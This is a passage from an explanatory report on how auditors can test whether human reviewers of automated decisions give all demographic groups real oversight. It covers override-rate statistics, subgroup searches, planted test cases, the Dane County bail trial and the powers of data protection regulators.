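These calculations assume that the cases are independent, which they often are not. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) points out that decisions by the same judicial officer are probably more closely related than decisions by different officers. If one reviewer handled all 92 cases and rarely overrides decisions for anyone, the lack of overrides may reflect that reviewer's habits and have nothing to do with the group. The best check is to compare how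 each reviewer treats different groups.

If that is impossible, statisticians commonly divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per reviewer and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 23 cases per reviewer and a ρ of 0.05, 92 cases provide about as much information as 44 independent ones.

### Searching combinations of traits

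Reviewers may neglect people with a particular combination of traits even when the review rate for each trait looks normal by itself. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a model that accepts only Black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the model accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. An office's review rates would show the same pattern if reviewers read only the files of Black men and white women.

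An auditor can define groups by ten yes-or-no traits, requiring a yes, requiring a no or ignoring each one, which gives 3^10 − 1 = 59,048 groups. Correcting for that many tests raises the number of cases needed without an override from 92 to only 168, because that number grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. But few of the groups will have 168 cases. In an office with 10,000 cases, a group defined by all ten traits would contain about ten on average.

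The search can also take too long. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find the worst-treated group. In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods often work. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression, for example, to find unequal error rates in a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. An auditor can apply their approach to review by training a model to predict, from people's traits alone, which recommendations reviewers changed. If the model predicts better than chance on cases it was not trained on, the rule it has learned describes a group worth investigating.

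Auditors cannot require equal rates for every possible group, because the cases that reviewers left unchanged form a group with no overrides, and an unlimited search would find it in any office. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that fairly simple rules can describe. A group fails their test only if the gap between its rate and the overall rate, multiplied by its share of the population, exceeds a chosen limit.

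This second restriction makes selective automation harder to find. Suppose the overall override rate is 8% and the limit is 0.01. A group with no overrides then fails only if it makes up more than 12.5% of all cases, because 0.125 × 0.08 = 0.01. A group with 2% of the cases passes even if nobody read any of its files. The auditor needs a much lower limit and enough data to make it reliable.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a later study by Kearns and colleagues found that common methods for making models fairer often met fairness targets for broad groups but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

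An organisation without group data can look for clusters of similar cases that it treats differently. Algorithm Audit offers a free tool for this, which works in four steps:

1. Put all the cases in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the chosen measure varies most, and split it into two clusters of similar cases.
3. Repeat the second step until the clusters reach a minimum size.
4. Use cases held back from the earlier steps to test whether the clusters really differ, with a correction for multiple tests.

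Holstege and colleagues tried the tool on the records of 214,599 students who received grants in 2014. It produced three clusters, in which DUO's software had rated 3%, 19% and 50% of the students as high risk. An estimated 10%, 17% and 41% of the students in these clusters had a non-European migration background. The tool had therefore found a cluster where students with this background were overrepresented, without using data on migration background.

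That test used the software's risk rating as its measure, but an auditor could instead use review time or whether anyone opened the file. According to *unsupervised bias detection*, Algorithm Audit's documentation for version 0.2.6, the tool needs only the features of each case and one number for the measure. The documentation describes the project as still in its early stages.

The tool's main weakness here is again that it can miss small groups. The researchers considered minimum cluster sizes of 5,000 to 30,000 students, so they could not have isolated a neglected group of 500. A lower minimum would allow smaller clusters, but there would be more of them to test. After the tool flags a cluster, someone must still work out who is in it and whether there is a good reason for the difference. The tool also cannot find a group whose members have no recorded features in common.

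*humancompatible.detect* (2025), another open-source toolkit, includes maximum subgroup discrepancy, a method that looks for the combination of traits whose share differs most between two sets of cases, such as those with and without overrides. A small group makes up only a small share of the cases without overrides, so even if it never appears among the overrides, the difference between its two shares is small.

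### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Even if an auditor rules out luck, reviewers may have changed few of a group's recommendations because the software was right. The override rate depends on three numbers:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers change, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they change. A decision log gives the override rate but not e, c or f.

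Reviewers with a 1% override rate may be catching most of the software's errors or very few of them. Suppose they changed 20 of the software's 2,000 recommendations for a group, and every change was correct. If the software made 25 errors, the reviewers caught 80% of them and missed 5. If it made 200 errors, they caught 10% and missed 180.

Veale and colleagues argue that better software leaves less room for meaningful disagreement. If they are right, this problem will grow. When one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer will change only about two in 2,000, with a 14% chance that none will need changing. An auditor could easily mistake that reviewer for someone who never opens a file.

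An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed 95% of its recommendations. The EDPS briefing cites this as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. That is a fair question, but careful officers could also agree with a good system 95% of the time.

High override rates are ambiguous too. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool in court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations departed from 30% of them, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendations. Under the EDPS checklist, a frequent need for human intervention is a sign that the software is deficient and should not be in use. An organisation may therefore have conflicting incentives, since a low override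 rate helps it defend its software but makes it harder to defend its reviewers.

Other parts of the log can settle some of these doubts. If South's reviewers opened no documents and spent 40 seconds on each claim, their agreement is not independent evidence that the software was right. But a long review time does not prove that a reviewer judged the claim independently, because a reviewer can keep a file open for nine minutes without thinking about it.

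For work that is not urgent, the EDPS briefing suggests that reviewers could record their own decision before they see the software's recommendation. An auditor could then measure, for each group, how often reviewers disagreed with the software and how often they changed their decision to match it. This takes more work, because reviewers must decide each case from the beginning, but an office could do it for a random sample. An auditor can measure c more directly by planting cases with known errors.

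### Using outcomes and appeals

Later outcomes can show whether a recommendation was right, but some outcomes are visible only after certain decisions. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A lender, for example, doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans. Similarly, a benefits office may discover that an approved claim was fraudulent, but it will rarely discover that a refused claim was valid. Holstege and colleagues had true outcomes for only 3,179 of 298,882 students (about 1%), all of whom DUO had reviewed manually.

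When cases are assigned to reviewers at random, lenient reviewers will approve some that strict reviewers would have refused, and the outcomes of those cases help show whether refusing them would have been right. Angelova and colleagues used random assignment in their study of bail judges and found that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

*Man and machine* also shows why recording the reasons for overrides is useful. In the study, the judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The judges who did better paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. An office that records reasons could test whether each one predicts the outcome, and whether reviewers use the poor predictors more often for some groups.

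An auditor can also compare the final decisions with those the software would have made alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, did this for decisions about which families to investigate. The researchers assumed that the software alone would select the cases with the highest risk scores, with the overall investigation rate unchanged. The gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status were smaller when workers decided with the software's help than they would have been with the software alone.

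In a benefits office, the same comparison would reveal any group for which reviewers made no difference to the results. It would not show whether the reviewers' changes for other groups were right. In child protection, for example, a county could investigate groups at equal rates and still fail to investigate a case that it should have.

Successful appeals are direct evidence of errors that reviewers missed. Suppose 40 people in South appeal decisions in which the reviewer agreed with the software, and the office reverses 24 of those decisions. South's reviewers changed only 7 recommendations, so they caught at most 23% of the errors (7 of 31). If the office reverses 40 such decisions in North, where reviewers changed 280 recommendations, North's reviewers caught at most 88% (280 of 320). The true shares could be lower in both districts, because some people with wrong decisions never appeal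 and some of the reviewers' changes may have been mistakes.

A low number of reversals is much weaker evidence. People may not know that they can appeal, and few will appeal a payment that is too high. An auditor who finds few appeals from a group should therefore reread some of its files before concluding that its members are satisfied. The EDPS briefing recommends easy ways to appeal or give feedback, and suggests using the results to look for patterns of harm across demographic groups.

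### How staff can game each measure

Staff who know what an auditor measures can improve the figures without improving their reviews.

| Measure | How to improve it without better review | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | Open every file and close it immediately | Count only cases in which a reviewer opened a relevant document |
| Override rate | Change the wording of letters or trivial sums | Count only changes that affect the outcome, and record their size |
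| Review time | Leave files open, or open several at once | Measure activity and look for overlapping reviews |
| Direction of overrides | Add harmless changes in the rarer direction | Reread a random sample of changes |
| Outcomes | Follow up only the decisions most likely to be right | Follow up a random sample |
| Appeal reversals | Settle complaints before they become formal appeals | Count every decision that changes after a complaint |

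The *CHAP* format could help separate changes of wording from changes of outcome, but in its example the reviewer sets the marker that distinguishes them. An auditor should compare the draft with the final version instead of relying on the marker.

Managers can also distort the figures. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that received different amounts of help. Staff could override the software, but the EDPS briefing reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A low override rate in those offices may have reflected the managers' wishes more than the quality of the software. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, used automated income comparisons to reclaim welfare payments. Its performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices, and many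 employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

Managers who choose the groups can also combine a neglected group with a larger, well-reviewed one. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the groups and minimum sizes before anyone sees the results.

A minimum override rate would be a particularly bad target. Suppose the software makes recommendations in 2,000 cases from one group and gets 25 wrong. If managers require reviewers to change at least 5% of those recommendations, the reviewers must make at least 100 changes, and at least 75 of them will replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

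## Tests with planted cases and what outside auditors can see

A decision log cannot show how many wrong recommendations reviewers miss, because nobody has marked which recommendations were wrong. To find out, an organisation has to test its reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that an office trained its reviewers, but not that they notice errors.

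### Planted cases

A planted case is a test case with a known wrong recommendation, which an auditor puts among the ordinary files to see whether a reviewer catches it. Suppose an auditor plants 100 such cases for each of two groups, and reviewers catch 62 for group A and 9 for group B. The gap is 53 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

0.53 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.53 ± 0.11,

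or about 42 to 64 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. Smaller gaps need more cases. If reviewers caught 62 and 52, the interval would run from about −4 to 24 points, and the auditor would need about 380 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

The planted errors must be equally hard to spot in both groups. An auditor can write each file once, make two versions that differ only in the claimant's name or nationality, and give them to different reviewers at random. This isolates prejudice well, but it misses other causes of neglect. If reviewers overlook group B's errors because they cannot read the language of its medical letters, they will catch the errors equally often when both versions are in English. The auditor therefore also needs to plant errors in files that look like group B's real ones.

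Some of the test files should contain correct recommendations. Otherwise, a reviewer who changed every recommendation would get a perfect score.

Researchers have used the same method in experiments. The EDPS briefing describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In a 2021 study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. Their choices were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

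### False threats in airport baggage

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with planted cases. Software adds a pre-recorded image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A screener who spots the image learns immediately that it was a test (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). The airport records the share of planted images that each screener detects, which averaged 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

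The false threats are also meant to improve screening. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and real bombs are extremely rare. Planted errors might likewise make benefits reviewers more alert, but the test would then overstate how well they had worked before it began.

Screeners can sometimes recognise the fakes. When 51 of them rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays but only 8% for images of bags. An office's test files could be similarly uneven. If the invented files for group B look more artificial than those for group A, reviewers may catch more of group B's planted errors while still neglecting its real claims.

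### Keeping planted errors harmless

A false gun at worst delays a passenger briefly, but a wrong recommendation on a real claim could stop someone's benefit. An office should use invented claimants or disguised copies of closed cases, with these safeguards:

- The systems that send letters and payments reject the test files' reference numbers.
- Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the test files and removes each one after the reviewer has finished.
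- The office leaves test files out of its official statistics and its software's training data.
- Managers allow extra staff time, so that real claimants do not wait longer. At nine minutes each, 200 test files take 30 hours.

The EDPS checklist includes planted anomalies, provided that they do not affect individuals or make operators perform worse. It suggests recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. *Human review*, audit guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. Neither document mentions comparing the results between groups.

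Managers should be slow to punish reviewers for a poor result. If almost everyone misses group B's errors, the likely cause is the workload, training or screen design. Reviewers who fear punishment also have a reason to warn each other about test files.

### Showing or hiding the recommendation

An office can also hide the software's recommendation in a random half of cases and compare the decisions, which helps to explain a low override rate. Suppose reviewers agree with 99% of the recommendations they see about group B. If their decisions also match 98% of the hidden recommendations, they and the software mostly agree independently. If their decisions match only 70%, seeing the recommendation changes the decision in about 29 of every 100 cases.

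A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment of this kind from 2017 to 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the design:

1. A clerk numbered new cases in order of arrival.
2. Staff calculated risk scores for every arrested person, using age and criminal history but not race or gender. The scores covered missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime.
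3. If the case number was even, the judge received the scores and a recommendation. If it was odd, the judge received neither.
4. The judge either released the person on a signed promise to return or required cash bail.

Imai and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases. In each half, judges released 705 people on a promise, which was 75% of the cases without the scores and 74% of the cases with them. Among women, the share rose from 79% without the scores to 84% with them, and among men it fell from 74% to 72%. Chance could easily produce differences of that size. In a more detailed analysis that took account of each person's estimated risk, the scores appeared to widen an existing gap between men and women. They had no significant effect on the racial gap among men. The sample included only 154 non-white women, too few for a separate estimate.

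In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a slightly updated version of the same data to test whether the recommendations made judges more accurate. They faced the selective labels problem, which is that nobody knows what a person who had to pay bail would have done if released on a promise. To solve it, they relied on the random assignment, which gives both halves about the same share of people who would commit no new crime. Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, judges with the scores release 530 such people on a promise and judges without the scores release 520. The judges with the scores must then have required needless bail from 10 fewer people, even though nobody can identify those people.

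The recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy overall, or for white, non-white, male or female arrestees. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that more people would have had to pay needless bail if the court had followed every recommendation automatically. This increase was statistically significant overall and for non-white and male arrestees, but unclear for white and female arrestees.

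Judges who saw the recommendation reached the same outcome in 75.5% of cases, compared with 69.9% for judges who did not see it, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing it. (*Man and machine* reports that judges who saw the recommendations departed from them 30% of the time, but in the trial's figures that is the rate for judges who did not see them.) In a 2024 preprint of the study, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the rise in agreement was clearest for white and male arrestees. Judges may have relied on the tool more for these groups, but a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another do not prove that the two effects differ.

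These analyses covered about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations when the judicial officer had the scores. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, for example, release on a promise fell from 58% to 45%. New crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail deterred only about 5% of people.

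An office that copies the Dane County design should make two changes. It should hide only the recommendation, because the Dane County printout also summarised the person's criminal history, so the trial measured the effect of the recommendation and the summary together. It should also include enough cases from each small group, even if the test has to run longer.

### Giving automated cases to a person

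Neither test shows anything about cases that never reach a reviewer. An office can check those cases by sending a random sample to a person who cannot see the software's output.

In the earlier example of a shared confidence threshold, software settled 3,600 of group A's cases and 850 of group B's. A 5% sample would include 180 cases from group A but only about 43 from group B. If the reviewer agreed with the software on all 43, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 7%, by the 3/n rule. Sampling 150 cases from each group would require 300 reviews, adding about 5% to the work of the office's reviewers. If the reviewer agreed on all 150 of group B's cases, that upper limit would fall to about 2%. If the software were in fact wrong in 8% of group B's automated cases, the larger sample would contain about 12 errors and the smaller one only three or four.

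The office should mix the sampled files into the ordinary queue. A reviewer who knows that a case would normally skip review can guess that the software was confident, and may look less closely. The EDPS checklist similarly recommends periodic tests of how operators decide without the system.

A disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong. If reviewers decide 5% of cases wrongly, they will disagree with perfect software in seven or eight of 150 cases. A second person, who sees neither answer, should decide the disputed cases. Approvals can take effect while this happens, but the office should hold refusals until someone has checked them.

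The same test works for early filters. Suppose a company takes 100 older and 100 younger applicants whom its software rejected and adds them to the recruiters' pile. If recruiters shortlist 20 of the older applicants and 5 of the younger ones, the filter is discarding older people whom recruiters would have shortlisted.

### What people outside the organisation can learn

Applicants, journalists and campaigners usually cannot run these tests, but they have other ways to find automated decisions.

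Under European and British data protection law, people can ask an organisation for the data it holds about them. The reply may include a score, a recommendation or a reviewer's notes. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, guidance that predates Britain's 2025 reforms, confirms that individual rights apply to AI systems. In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why an organisation consulted their data, though usually not which employee did so. If a complete log shows that nobody opened the file before the claim was refused, software almost certainly made the decision.

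A claimant cannot use such a request to see how the office treated anyone else, and the office might not log when staff open files. The office may also object that the answer would reveal trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a regulator or court, not the organisation, must then weigh the competing interests.

**Freedom of information requests** are better for comparing groups, because anyone can ask a public body for its automation and override rates by nationality or age. The figures could prove that the groups get different amounts of review. But the body generally does not have to produce statistics it does not hold, and it may refuse if the answer would help people evade its checks or cost too much to find. If it replies that it has no override rates by group, it at least admits that it does not monitor them. Private employers, banks and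 insurers are mostly outside these laws.

Even basic staffing figures can be useful. If 12 reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year and together handle 240,000 claims, they have an average of 4.8 minutes per claim. That limits how thorough the reviews can be overall, but does not show whose claims got less time.

People can pool the records of their own cases, as more than 170 Uber drivers did when a human rights organisation complained on their behalf. If 60 claimants from group B obtain their logs and find that nobody opened 57 of the files, those 57 decisions were automated. But 57 out of 60 is not a reliable estimate for group B as a whole, because people who had a bad experience are more likely to join the complaint. A union could get a better estimate by choosing members at random before it knows how their cases went, and it could include members of group A to compare the two groups.

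In a matched application test, a tester sends employers pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group. Suppose that, in 400 pairs, 40 employers invite only the group A applicant and 15 invite only the group B applicant. If the two versions were equally likely to succeed, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show whether software or a recruiter caused it. Testers might once have put an unusual question in a cover letter to see whether anyone answered, but language models can now answer it too. Identity checks can block false applications, and a false claim for benefits or a visa may be a crime.

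A rejection that arrives in the middle of the night, within an hour of applying, as one of Derek Mobley's allegedly did, suggests that nobody read the application, although a recruiter in another time zone may have. A slow reply is even weaker evidence of who made the decision, because an employer can set its software to delay rejections. Differences in reply times between groups are a reason to request the logs, but they do not measure how many decisions were automated.

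### What regulators can demand

Data protection authorities in the EU can order an organisation to provide any information they need for an investigation. They can also audit it and get access to its premises and equipment. The ICO has broadly similar powers. A regulator can therefore examine the whole log, including the cases of people who never complained, and calculate the rates for each group.

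Regulators can also examine arrangements between employers and software suppliers that applicants would rarely see. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* found that some suppliers had wrongly classified themselves as processors, companies that only handle data on a client's behalf. Some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters who used their tools, often under vague contracts. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations.

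In March 2026 the ICO published findings from its work with more than 30 employers, which often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that having staff design a tool does not count as such involvement, because people design a system long before it makes decisions about anyone and so cannot change a particular applicant's result. Participants in an ICO discussion also said it was hard to show that human involvement was more than token.

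Even a regulator cannot recover records that an organisation never made, and investigations can be slow. The Uber drivers complained in 2020, but the Dutch regulator did not fine the company for automated decisions until August 2026, after two smaller fines arising from the same complaint. But EU authorities can order an organisation to change its processing in a specified way to comply with the law. They could arguably use that power to require an office to plant errors in each group's files and report how many its reviewers catch.
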